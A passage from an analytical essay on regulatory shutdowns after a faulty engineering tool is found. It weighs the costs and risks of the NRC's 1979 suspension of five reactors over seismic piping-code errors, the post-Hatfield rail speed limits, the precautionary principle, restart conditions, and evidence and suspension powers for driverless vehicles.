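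If V and F are small, T cancels out and the rule becomes r × L > c. The length of the reanalysis then affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. A large F favours keeping the system running when the reanalysis will be finished within days.

Suppose engineers can inspect some pipe supports only while a reactor is off. They have a 5% chance of finding a fault, and finding it would avoid an expected loss of $40 million. V is then $2 million, minus the cost of the inspection. A computer recalculation adds nothing to V, because engineers can do it whether or not the reactor is running. But the recalculation can change r, so the operator should repeat the comparison as results arrive.

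### What the 1979 shutdown cost

The main cost of the 1979 shutdown was replacement electricity. The NRC collected figures from the owners and gave Senator Hart the net daily cost, meaning the cost of the extra coal, oil or purchased power minus that of the nuclear fuel saved. The table multiplies these figures by the length of each suspension.

| Reactor | Main replacement fuel | Net cost per day | Days suspended | Total |
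| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Coal | $160,000 | About 150 | $24 million |
| Maine Yankee | Oil at $16 a barrel | $450,000 | 72 | $32 million |
| Surry 1 | Oil at $18 a barrel | $340,000 | 162 | $55 million |
| FitzPatrick | Oil at $16 a barrel | $330,000 | 154 | $51 million |

The total is about $160 million in 1979 money. The NRC gave no figure for Surry 2, which would have been off anyway.

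The cost of replacing a reactor's output depended more on the replacement fuel than on the reactor's size. In NRC's *Preliminary Assessment* (1979), written two days after the orders, staff estimated that replacing Beaver Valley's output would cost $4.3 million a month with coal and $13.4 million with oil. They also estimated that a household would pay about $3.40 more a month in New England and 75 cents more in New York State. No region expected a shortage. According to Kenneke, summer forecasts showed at least 2,800 megawatts of spare capacity in each region without the suspended reactors, although they did not fully allow for unexpected breakdowns.

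Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, puts the cost of the shutdown at $350 million or more. It came during the oil crisis that followed the Iranian revolution, and he estimates that it raised US oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day. At $20 a barrel for about three months, the extra oil would cost roughly his figure.

Devanney's oil estimate is probably too high. The NRC's figures for the three reactors whose power would be replaced with oil add up to 75,000 barrels a day. The Energy Department also counted Beaver Valley, arguing that burning coal to replace it would leave less coal power for other regions, which would then burn oil. Its estimates for the four reactors add up to only about 92,000 barrels a day. Devanney includes a fifth reactor, Surry 2. But FitzPatrick's owner expected to burn 32,000 barrels a day to replace that reactor's full output, and at that rate replacing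 all five at full power would take about 157,000.

Devanney's point about prices is stronger. Oil rose from about $13 to $30 a barrel during 1979, and the NRC's figures assume $16 to $18. At $20, the table's total rises to about $190 million. The table also leaves out the time drivers spent queuing for petrol, though 75,000 barrels a day was only 1.5% of the 5 million that Devanney says the revolution took off the market.

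### How bad an accident would have justified the shutdown

At $160,000 a day, keeping Beaver Valley shut cost about $58 million a year. Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on how often dangerous earthquakes strike the site and how likely one was to cause a severe accident because of the suspect pipes.

Seismologists express the first as a return period, the average time between earthquakes of a given strength or greater. If the return period is N years, the chance in any one year is about 1/N. The shutdown pays for itself if the loss from an accident exceeds:

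$58 million × N ÷ q

Here q is the extra chance of a severe accident, given the earthquake, from running with the suspect pipes.

The NRC estimated a return period of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 years for Beaver Valley's design earthquake, based on peak ground acceleration. But some parts might have exceeded their limits in weaker shaking, which the NRC expected every few hundred years or more. The table uses 300 years for the weaker shaking.

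| Return period | q = 100% | q = 10% | q = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 years | $18 billion | $180 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| 1,000 years | $58 billion | $580 billion | $5.8 trillion |
| 10,000 years | $580 billion | $5.8 trillion | $58 trillion |

*Smallest accident loss that would justify the Beaver Valley shutdown, in 1979 dollars.*

For comparison, in 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at about 21.5 trillion yen, or somewhat under $60 billion in 1979 dollars. A loss of that size would justify the shutdown only if an earthquake with a 1,000-year return period were almost certain to cause the accident. With a 300-year return period, q, the probability that the earthquake causes the accident, would have to be about 30%.

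The risk was probably lower. Denton told Congress that a plant can tolerate bent pipes and even some failed supports, because other supports take up the load. Suppliers also tend to deliver stronger steel than the specification requires. Denton estimated that the criteria for nuclear plants were 8 to 20 times more conservative than those for hospitals and schools facing the same earthquake.

The staff's later estimate of core-melt risk supports the same conclusion. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If the earthquake design deficiencies made it three to four times as high, they added 1 to 1.5 chances in 10,000. Removing all the added risk would justify $58 million a year only if a core melt cost $390 billion to $580 billion, and many core melts would release little radiation.

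On these figures, the shutdown is hard to defend by expected cost alone, but the figures are weak. The return periods are based mostly on historical accounts of what people felt, and the NRC warned that estimates for a single site could differ by more than a factor of ten. No one could calculate q in March either, because no one yet knew how badly PIPESTRESS had understated the loads.

The answer also varies from plant to plant. At Maine Yankee, the NRC's estimates of the earthquake's return period went as low as 50 years when it considered how strongly the ground would shake at different frequencies. With that return period, the shutdown, which cost $164 million a year, would have been justified if the earthquake was certain to cause an accident costing about $8 billion. An accident was far from certain, since the error turned out to affect only 19 lines.

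V was probably small, because the owners of 15 other affected reactors were able to review their piping without shutting down over the error.

### Whether a regulator may ignore the cost

Devanney's more basic objection is that the NRC did not try to compare cost with risk. He reports that Hendrie told a Senate hearing that the shutdown would "cost consumers an arm and a leg", and that nobody had calculated the price because the agency's responsibility was safety. Devanney thinks any sane comparison would have led the NRC to keep the plants running and leave any repairs until the next planned outage.

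He is right about the comparison. Staff estimated the cost within two days of the orders, but a month later Kenneke told the commissioners that neither they nor the owners were weighing that cost against the risk. Kenneke said this was partly because it was hard to predict what a severe earthquake would do.

The NRC's lawyers thought the law limited such a comparison. They concluded that the agency had no authority to consider broad economic effects such as oil imports when deciding what safety required, though they admitted the answer was "by no means clear". But once a plant met the minimum standard, the NRC could reject further measures that cost a great deal and added little safety. It could also let the reactors run through the summer and winter peaks in demand, with repairs in between, if it first found that this created no undue risk.

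There are good reasons for a minimum safety standard that does not depend on cost. The people near a reactor bear most of the danger, while customers over a much wider area share the savings from keeping it running. If operators could always avoid a shutdown by citing its cost, the largest plants would have the least reason to keep their safety cases sound, because they cost the most to replace. Aviation has similar rules, which ground an aircraft above a certain risk however briefly it would fly.

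But somebody still has to decide how high to set the minimum. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff points out that a 10-mile-an-hour speed limit would almost eliminate fatal road accidents, and that closing the mines would end injuries to miners. No one seriously proposes either, so society does accept some danger in return for other benefits. Whoever sets a fixed minimum still makes this trade-off, but in advance.

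The 1979 dispute was about whether the five reactors had fallen below the minimum safety standard or only lacked proof that they met it, and the lawyers' answer does not settle this. If missing proof counts as falling below the standard, every serious tool flaw requires a shutdown, whatever the cost. If it doesn't, regulators can consider cost when deciding how long a plant may run while engineers restore the proof.

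The NRC later made more use of cost estimates. In a study for the agency, Guziel (1983) proposed that analysts describe a shutdown, identify the benefits lost and then quantify them. The NRC also published updated replacement costs for short shutdowns of 109 reactors, to help it decide when to require modifications.

### Deaths and illness from replacement power

Even a regulator that refuses to weigh lives against money should care about substitution risk, because the tradeoff is between some people's health and other people's. Electricity provides the clearest evidence, since when a reactor shuts down, something has to replace its output or customers have to use less.

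Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1985 shutdown of all five reactors at its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants. Browns Ferry stopped in March after years of safety violations and a problem with the instruments that measured a reactor's water level. Sequoyah stopped in August, before an NRC audit, because a contractor's review had found that operators might not be able to shut the reactors down safely after an accident. Sequoyah stayed shut for about three years and Browns Ferry for about five.

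Coal plants in the same network replaced the lost electricity almost one for one, but some increased their output much more than others. Severnini compared births in the counties around these plants over the eighteen months before and after the shutdown, using counties whose plants hardly changed their output as the control group.

In the counties where coal output rose most, average particle pollution rose from the 40s to the 50s in micrograms per cubic metre, still below the legal limit of 75 at the time. Babies there weighed about 134 grams (about 5%) less than expected. Studies have linked low birth weight to heart disease and lower earnings later in life, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. Severnini found no statistically significant effect where pollution rose from the 30s to the 40s.

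The evidence for the apparent threshold of 50 depends on a few groups of counties, so it is weaker than the evidence for the shift to coal. A drought also cut hydroelectric output in the 1980s and may have forced the coal plants to run harder than the reactor shutdowns alone would have. The study measured birth weight and length of pregnancy rather than deaths, so its result can't be subtracted directly from the expected deaths in a reactor accident.

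The same substitution may happen on a larger scale. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* models each US generating unit through a year without nuclear power. In its model, coal, gas and oil plants make up the difference and emit more pollution. Coal replaced most of Beaver Valley's power in 1979, but the NRC's figure of $160,000 a day did not account for the pollution from burning it.

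Higher electricity prices can also kill people, even without extra pollution. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's reactors stopped and power companies bought more fossil fuel, which raised prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. It found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. This was more than its estimate of deaths from the accident itself, and the paper suggested that halting the reactors had done more harm than the accident.

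That comparison does not show that the halt was a mistake, because no decision made after the accident could undo its deaths. The relevant comparison is with the deaths that the other reactors would have caused if they had kept running, which the study did not estimate. The version published in 2021 has a milder title, and its abstract omits the comparison with the accident.

These deaths were also partly avoidable. If people died because they could not afford to heat their homes, the government could have subsidised heating during cold spells while the reactors stayed off. The harm from a halt depends on what else the authorities do, so they should look for ways to reduce that harm before treating it as a reason to keep the system running.

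### Britain's railways after Hatfield

On 17 October 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, when a rail shattered beneath it. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Kemp explains in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that repeated loading by train wheels had filled the rail with fatigue cracks. Investigators also saw a December 1999 letter warning that the specification used by Railtrack, which owned the track, did not guard against this kind of cracking.

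The warning cast doubt on every rail that had passed inspection under the specification. RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield* describes the fear that similar cracks lay undetected along hundreds of miles of track. Railtrack imposed emergency speed limits at nearly 2,000 sites, a response that Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* describes as out of proportion to the risk. Railtrack had contracted out so much of its maintenance that it knew too little about its track to limit them to fewer sites. Poor records therefore made the precaution more disruptive and slowed the search for faults.

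Many passengers stayed away because the trains were so slow. The BBC reported that passenger numbers had fallen by almost half, and that safety experts quoted by *The Economist* expected the extra road traffic to cause five deaths and 75 serious injuries. Under the transport department's valuation of a serious injury at about a ninth of a death, the injuries are a greater loss than the deaths.

Evans and Addison's figures allow a check on the estimate. Travelling in a car is about ten times as dangerous per kilometre as travelling in a train. But walking to and from stations accounts for 65% of rail passengers' risk of death on the whole journey. Moving a journey from rail to road therefore only about doubles the deaths, adding 98 per billion journeys.

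Passengers made about 950 million journeys a year on Britain's railways, or 79 million a month. If half of these journeys had moved to the roads, about four more people would have died each month, and the extra deaths would have reached five in between five and six weeks. But a minister told Parliament in December that passenger revenue was down by only 13% (Hansard, 2000). If journeys fell by the same proportion and all the lost journeys were made by car instead, about one more person would have died each month.

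However, some people who would have travelled by train took a coach or stayed at home, and staying at home carries no transport risk. On Evans and Addison's averages, total deaths rise only if more than about 46% of the lost rail journeys move to cars. The true threshold is probably lower, because half-empty trains can still hit people at level crossings. The minister said that even if everybody had switched to driving, road travel would have risen by only about 1%. His department's monitoring had found no significant increase, although bad weather could have hidden a small one.

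The speed limits may also have made the railway itself more dangerous. Drivers had to consult up to 16 pages of special instructions, according to *The Economist*, which could have made them more likely to miss a red signal. The BBC said signals passed at red were ten times more likely than broken rails to lead to a fatal accident. If this means that missed signals pose ten times the total danger of broken rails, a 10% rise in missed signals would cancel the benefit of preventing every broken-rail accident.

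The benefit of the speed limits is just as uncertain. The Railway Gazette counted only two deaths from broken-rail derailments between 1967 and Hatfield. Adding Hatfield's four gives six deaths in 33 years, and at that rate the limits would have had to prevent every such accident for 27 years to save five lives. But inspectors had found the cracking even in rails less than a year old, so the old rate may no longer have applied. One derailment can also kill many people, and the 1967 crash at Hither Green killed 49. A 10% chance of another crash like that would have meant about five expected deaths, the same as the estimated number on the roads.

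Blanket speed limits were reasonable for a short period while Railtrack found out how widespread the cracking was. Keeping them for months was harder to justify, at least where inspectors had found no serious cracks. The railway needed over two years of rail replacement to return to normal, and Railtrack collapsed.

### The precautionary principle

Some people would reject these calculations as too uncertain to guide a decision about a possible disaster. They often appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, states a weak version, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment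 even if the science is not settled, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the activity.

Under the weak version, the NRC should not wait for proof that the pipes would break before acting on a tool flaw, but it may consider the cost. The strong version seems to require a shutdown until the owner proves that the pipes are sound.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids both action and inaction. Running Beaver Valley put its neighbours at risk of a meltdown, while shutting it exposed other people to the risks of coal smoke. The principle prohibits both choices because it applies even when harm is uncertain. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice a vivid danger, such as a reactor accident, and ignore the dangers of preventing it.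 He does not object to the weak version, and he accepts some extra caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

Defenders reply that he has chosen a careless version of the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues for choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under three conditions he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives.

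The 1979 shutdown only partly met these conditions. A meltdown was an unacceptable outcome, and the probabilities were unreliable, though not completely unknown. It is much more doubtful that people cared little about $160 million and 75,000 barrels of oil a day during an oil crisis. Hatfield fits the conditions even less well, because analysts had good figures for road deaths and both choices put lives at risk.

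Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers the charge of paralysis more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires anyone using the principle to state how severe a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. If the precaution itself risks a harm that meets the same standard, they may not use that version of the principle to support it. Among the remaining precautions, they should prefer the cheaper ones.

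Suppose the standard forbids any scientifically plausible threat of making a region uninhabitable. It then rules out running a reactor with badly weakened pipes but permits burning coal for five months, so it supports a shutdown. If the standard forbids any plausible threat to health, it rules out both and cannot support a shutdown. For the speed limits after Hatfield, a standard of a few deaths would count against both fast trains and extra car journeys, so the operator has to estimate how many deaths each choice would cause.

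Steel's test avoids the contradiction, but its result depends heavily on where someone sets the standard. A high standard covers a rare meltdown but not the steady damage from coal smoke, even if the smoke harms more people over the years. An operator who uses a high standard should therefore still estimate the smaller harms and look for a substitute that causes fewer of them.

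## Decide when the system may return to full service

The cost of a halt grows every day, so the regulator should state at the start what will end it. The NRC did this in its shutdown orders of March 1979. Each owner had to reanalyse the affected piping with a computer code that did not let loads of opposite sign cancel, and make any changes the results required. The NRC told other plants that, until the owners had done so, it would assume the piping might have less margin than its designers intended.

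Before a system returns to full service, engineers need to replace the faulty tool and show that the new one works, since it may have faults of its own. They also need to reanalyze each claim that depended on the old tool and repair any real faults they find. Some of this work can continue after a partial return if the regulator sets a deadline for it and decides in advance what would stop the system again.

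### Checking the replacement codes

Stone & Webster redid its calculations with NUPIPE and SHOCK 3, a code that combined loads by methods the NRC accepted. The NRC told Senator Hart that it had checked the replacement codes by reading the programs and by using benchmark problems and a real problem from each plant.

The owners or their contractors had to solve benchmark problems that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had solved independently. The NRC had planned these problems in 1974, when there were too many stress codes for its staff to review one by one. By December 1977, according to the NRC, there were five problems, ranging from a simple structure under a steady load to a reactor's main cooling circuit in an earthquake.

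Benchmarks can reveal a wrong method only in the features that their problems use. The developer of ADLPIPE had verified his code against hand calculations and against published vibration results, yet it could still add earthquake loads with their signs, so that opposite loads cancelled. Presumably none of his tests shook a pipe in three independent directions in one run. A reviewer can guard against this by also running the faulty code on the benchmarks. If it passes, the benchmarks cannot show that the error is gone.

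Brookhaven calculated its answers with SAP-IV, a program from the University of California at Berkeley. ADLPIPE's developer had rewritten part of his code in 1976 using SAP-IV's techniques, so agreement between the two programs would be weaker evidence that their answers are correct.

For the second check, each owner sent the NRC a typical piping problem from its plant, with the solution, and Brookhaven solved it again. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* reports that, for Maine Yankee, Brookhaven's figures for vibration, movement, force and stress differed from Stone & Webster's by no more than 10%. The NRC considered this difference within the accuracy of the analyses.

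Recalculating a real problem can expose errors that simple benchmarks miss, including errors in how the firm's engineers used the code. But if an error affects one calculation in 20, a single recalculation has only a 5% chance of finding it. The chance may be lower if the firm under review picks the problem, and Stone & Webster submitted the one for Maine Yankee. Recalculation also can't reveal that a drawing used by both teams is wrong, and wrong drawings were the more common kind of fault in 1979.

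A 10% disagreement also matters more for some pipes than others. Stone & Webster reported that at Beaver Valley, the stress in one set of pipes that removes heat after a shutdown was 98% of the limit for the weaker of the plant's two design earthquakes. If that figure had been 10% too low, the actual stress would have been over the limit. Reviewers should therefore choose some of the problems closest to their limits, as well as a few at random.

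Finally, NRC staff read parts of each program to see how it combined loads. Reading the code is the most direct way to confirm that a known error is gone, and it can reveal mistakes that no test problem triggers. But the staff could have missed a fault in the parts they didn't read. The code they read also has to match the version that engineers ran.

Maine Yankee's owner had trouble with this last point. Engineers had analysed about 86 other piping problems there with four versions of an older code, and the owner could produce a code listing only for the last. In May 1979 it found a listing of an early development version, which suggested that the first three versions might contain a second error, in how they calculated the rate at which pipes vibrate. That matters because a pipe shakes hardest when an earthquake's motion is close to the pipe's natural rate of vibration.

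None of the three checks exposed the defect in NUPIPE that came to light that December. The defect occurred only when four unusual conditions were present at once. It turned out not to have affected the five reactors, but the NRC had already let four of them restart based on the new calculations. Operators should therefore keep the input files from a reanalysis so that they can search them if someone finds a fault in the new tool.

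### When engineers adjust the analysis until it passes

Even with a sound code, engineers who keep changing the assumptions of a reanalysis until a failing part passes may clear a part that is too weak. Each change may be reasonable on its own. Suppose five defensible methods each have a 10% chance of passing a support that is too weak, and their errors are independent. If engineers try all five and accept any pass, the chance of clearing the weak support is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

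In 1979, the plant owners usually preferred to redo calculations rather than install new hardware. At the June briefing, an NRC official called the approach at the oldest US plants "sharpening the pencil", meaning that more refined methods would show that most of the piping was adequate.

At Beaver Valley, engineers changed other parts of the analysis as well as the way the code added loads. The plant stands on soil, and they adopted a newer model of how the ground and buildings move together, which generally predicted less shaking than the original. An earthquake loads a pipe by shaking the pipe's mass and by moving its attachment points relative to one another. For the stronger design earthquake, engineers stopped counting the second effect, called anchor movement, on many supports.

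These changes affected the result a great deal. Stone & Webster reported in August 1979 on 1,060 supports:

| Outcome | Supports |
| --- | --- |
| Passed without the special criteria | 666 |
| Passed without the anchor-movement load, or with a higher limit for snubbers that had to bear the load only once | 386 |
| Modified | 8 |

More than a third of the supports therefore passed on changed criteria, and fewer than one in a hundred needed new hardware.

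There is a good case that the changes were legitimate. The NRC regarded the original soil model as too pessimistic and accepted the newer method for plants then applying for licences. The industry's current piping code no longer required engineers to count anchor movement in the strongest earthquake, because the load from that movement stops growing once the pipe has bent far enough to follow its attachment points. The older code had no detailed rules on earthquakes.

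The newer code allowed pipe stresses of up to 2.4 times a basic limit in the strongest earthquake, but the engineers kept to the plant's original figure of 1.8. The NRC also asked where the new soil model predicted more shaking than the old one. Seventeen piping problems still relied on the old model. Three of them involved pipes that vibrated at frequencies where the difference could matter, and the engineers checked that all three had enough margin.

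The main objection to the changes is their timing. The NRC told Senator Hart that many supports "could not be found acceptable" until engineers removed the anchor-movement load from the calculations. A pass would have been stronger evidence if the engineers had chosen the criteria before running the calculations, because they could not have picked them for their effect on the failures. The argument for ignoring anchor movement is also weaker for some supports than for pipes, because a steel pipe can bend a long way, but an anchor bolt in concrete may break before the load stops growing.

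Fixing every criterion in advance would have forced the owner to keep a soil model that engineers had good reason to reject, and perhaps to strengthen hundreds of sound supports. A better rule is to write down the methods, loads and limits before the first run, and to allow later changes only for reasons independent of the failures. Engineers should then apply any change to every part, including those that had passed, and report the results under both the original and the changed criteria.

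They should also keep linked assumptions together. Larry Shao of the NRC told the commissioners that the designers of older plants had assumed a milder earthquake than current guidance specified, but also that pipes lose less energy as they vibrate (0.5 to 1%, against 2 to 3%). These differences nearly cancelled out. An engineer who combined the milder earthquake with the newer, higher energy loss would calculate lower loads than under either standard.

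On balance, the changes at Beaver Valley seem defensible for a short period, because a relaxed criterion is easier to accept when it expires within weeks. The owner first proposed to use them that way. Duquesne Light asked in its *Request to Modify the Commission's March 13, 1979 "Order to Show Cause"* (1979) to run the reactor for six or seven weeks, until it needed new fuel. Engineers would first make the modifications needed for the stronger earthquake, then strengthen about two dozen more supports during refuelling to meet the stricter stress limits for the weaker one.

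### Returning in stages

Maine Yankee returned to service first, partly because the problem there was smaller than the NRC had feared. Only 19 of the 39 runs of the faulty code for the plant involved safety-related piping. The plant also stands on bedrock, so engineers could redo the piping calculations without a new model of the ground.

The NRC let the plant restart in May although the possible second error was still unresolved. Engineers had analysed about 76 piping problems with the suspect versions of the older code. They had checked ten of these against a later version, and three of the ten against NUPIPE as well, and all ten met their stress limits. By the 3/n rule, ten passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 30% among the rest. But the NRC had no evidence that any of those pipes was overstressed, and the owner promised to reanalyse all of them within 60 days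 of restarting.

The NRC took a larger risk at FitzPatrick, where it lifted the suspension in August with 381 of 989 pipe supports still unanalysed. Staff had prepared by telling the owner what they would require for temporary and for unlimited operation, and by asking it to use the supports already analysed to predict the condition of the others (Polk, 1979, *Open Meeting on June 19, 1979 with the Power Authority*).

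The owner had started with the 335 supports that workers could not reach while the reactor was running, including those on the main cooling circuit. Only one had a safety factor below two, meaning that it could carry less than twice its calculated load. From this the NRC predicted that "very few, if any" of the remaining supports would fall below two. It allowed the restart on these terms:

- The owner had to finish the analysis within 60 days, and plan to complete at least one of each set of duplicate safety systems within 30.
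- It had to report any inoperable support within 24 hours. It then had at most seven days to fix the system, unless it could show that the support or the system would still work.
- It had to shut the reactor down and inspect the unfinished piping after any shaking above 0.01 g, a small fraction of the plant's design earthquake of 0.15 g.

The prediction was wrong. Power Authority of the State of New York's *Pipe Stress Reevaluation Program* (1979) reports that 23 of the 381 supports were inoperable and that 37 others needed strengthening but could wait until the next refuelling. Together, these made up 16% of the group, compared with 5% of the 608 supports analysed before the restart. According to James A. FitzPatrick Nuclear Power Plant's *Prompt Reportable Occurrence* (1979), engineers calculated in at least one case that the attached pipes would not work without the failed supports.

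The supports the owner analysed first were a poor guide to the others because they were not chosen at random. They came from different parts of the plant, and the August count may have included some the owner had already strengthened. A random sample of a few dozen supports from the accessible areas would have given the NRC a better estimate before it decided.

The restart terms limited the harm from this mistake. The owner reported each inoperable support on time, then repaired it or showed that the system would work without it. The brief period also helped. If the design earthquake strikes once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of one in 60 days is about 1 in 6,000. The shutdown rule for mild shaking added less protection, because it could not help if the first earthquake was strong.

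The Energy Department is stricter than the NRC, requiring its contractors to submit their evaluation before they lift any restrictions. The NRC's approach is reasonable when the most dangerous failures are already covered, as they were at FitzPatrick, where the owner had finished with the main cooling circuit. It would have been much harder to justify if the 381 supports had included those for that circuit.

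### Suspensions without a stated end

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake of stopping a system without saying what would let it restart. On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, to stay shut down because the agency lacked "reasonable assurance" that it could run safely. *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, calls this an indefinite shutdown.

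In August the NRC set up a board to hold hearings on whether the reactor could run again and on what conditions. It sensibly told the board to settle the issues behind the suspension before considering longer-term improvements. Even so, Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985, more than six years after the order. Some of the delay was justified, partly by doubts about the company's honesty that led to a criminal conviction in 1984. But when nobody has defined what assurance is missing, the owner cannot plan how to end the suspension, and opponents can always argue that the assurance is still missing.

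Specific conditions for restart can help a system return to service quickly, even after a serious event. After an earthquake shook the two North Anna reactors in Virginia in August 2011, the NRC gave their owner a list of actions to complete before restarting them, as Power Magazine's *NRC Extends Bellefonte Construction Permit, Issues Conditions for North Anna Restart* reported. The agency approved the restart that November.

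The conditions should also relate to the reason for the suspension. A petition asked the NRC to keep Maine Yankee shut partly to give its owner an incentive to finish an unrelated analysis. The NRC replied that lifting the order required resolving the issues that had led to it, which concerned the faulty codes. If the other analysis had revealed a danger, the NRC could have issued a separate order with its own conditions.

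Regulators should be equally strict about reassurances in a restart order, since an unsupported one would repeat the problem that led to the suspension. The draft order for Maine Yankee included a claim that the plant could withstand a stronger earthquake than it was designed for. NRC commissioner Ahearne (1979), in *Maine Yankee Seismic Analysis Order*, objected that the staff's safety evaluation did not support the claim and that the order did not need it. Fellow commissioner Kennedy (1979), in *Proposed Termination of Order to Show Cause (Maine Yankee)*, wanted the staff either to delete the claim or to supply its basis. The final order left it out.

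### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Did the regulator state what would end the suspension, and do those conditions address the reason for it?
2. Has someone outside the toolmaker read the corrected part of the tool, in the version that engineers actually ran?
3. Does the corrected tool pass independent test problems that the faulty one fails?
4. Did the reviewer choose the real cases for recalculation, including some close to their limits?
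5. Have inspectors compared the inputs with the system as built?
6. Did engineers record their methods, loads and limits before seeing any results?
7. For each later change, is there a reason other than a failed result, and did engineers apply the change to parts that had already passed?
8. How many parts pass only under the changed criteria, and when does permission to rely on those criteria expire?
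9. Has the operator repaired every fault that could cause an accident or disable the protection against one?
10. If some analysis remains, does the prediction about it come from a random sample of the unfinished part?
11. Has the regulator set a deadline for the remaining work, a time limit for reporting and repairing faults, and a finding or event that would stop the system again?

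## Driverless vehicles and medical software

Regulators already approve AI systems in driverless vehicles and medical software. Companies in both fields can often change every copy of a product within days, whereas three of the reactors shut down in 1979 stayed off for about five months. But someone still has to show that the change worked, and some recent repairs to driverless cars have failed.

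### The evidence that a driverless car is safe

A developer can test a driverless car on public roads, stage scenarios on a track, or run the driving software in a simulator. Road tests take place in real conditions but include few dangerous events. On a track, engineers can make a dummy pedestrian step out from behind a van, but they can repeat the test only a limited number of times. A simulator can repeat it millions of times with different speeds, distances and light, but its results are only as accurate as its models of the sensors, the road and other people.

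In California, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a death support an upper limit of 6,000 fatal events per 100 million miles, about 5,500 times the rate for human drivers. The required miles can reveal a car that drives badly, but the safety case needs other evidence about deaths.

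California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 25,000 test miles from a company that wants to add a new type of road or a much higher speed, and allows it to use simulation to support its updated safety case.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sorts test scenarios into three kinds. Nominal scenarios cover ordinary traffic, critical scenarios include rare conditions such as low sun dazzling a camera, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. The car must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it must be no more dangerous overall than a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job.

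### How regulators judge a simulator

The EU regulation has a separate part on the credibility of "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that simulate a car and its surroundings. Assessors consider what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, and whether its data and algorithms are sound. They also consider how much training its users need and whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive.

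The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted an international regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. California's Article 3.8 requires safety cases to follow relevant standards and best practices but sets no criteria of its own for simulators.

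Assessors can check a simulator by staging some scenarios on a track, running the same ones in the simulator, and comparing where the car starts to brake. Suppose the braking points agree to within half a metre in 200 scenarios, all in dry daylight. That is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in those conditions, but little evidence that it is accurate in heavy rain, which scatters the light from a car's laser sensors.

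A simulator flaw can affect a whole fleet at once, because the cars in a fleet usually run the same software. Suppose a simulator makes traffic cones easier to detect than they really are. In simulation, the car enters a closed lane once in 10,000 approaches, but on the road it does so once in 100. If 3,000 cars each approach one closed lane a week, the company expects a car to enter one about every three weeks, but it happens 30 times a week.

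All the cars have the same weakness, so the company has to identify the affected driving conditions rather than the affected cars. These are the conditions it cleared by simulation alone. It could keep the fleet out of those conditions, such as freeways at night in the rain, and continue operating where road or track tests provide separate evidence of safety.

### Who can stop a driverless fleet

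California's DMV has the most detailed powers. When a problem does not require a full suspension, the agency can limit the number of cars, the roads they use or their hours, or require a person in the car. It can act immediately if the service poses an "imminent hazard" or if the company misrepresented safety information, and it can immediately suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving software.

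If the company merely submitted incorrect information, which seems to best describe an honest simulator error, the DMV has to give 30 days' notice before suspending the permit. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the DMV must postpone the suspension if it hasn't reached a decision by the starting date. A fleet could run for a month or more on evidence known to be wrong, unless the DMV found an imminent hazard. If the company had known of the error when it applied, the DMV could probably suspend the permit the same day.

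The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not license cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they find a safety defect. NHTSA can order a recall only after it has investigated, made an initial decision and let the manufacturer respond. It would need evidence about the car itself, because a faulty simulator is not a defect in the car.

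Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals best with undercutting evidence. The transport secretary authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, judged by principles that aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation if the vehicle is shown to no longer pass this test, or while a suspicion that it no longer passes is investigated. A simulator flaw could justify such a suspicion before anyone has shown that the cars are dangerous.

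A suspension based on suspicion has to end soon after the enquiry ends, but the Act sets no deadline for the enquiry. In urgent cases, the minister can suspend first and hear the company's objections afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

The phrase "no longer" may cause difficulty, because a company could argue that its car has not changed since approval and so cannot have stopped passing the test. Ministers could avoid this argument by making sound test evidence a condition of authorisation, since failing to meet a condition is a separate ground for suspension.

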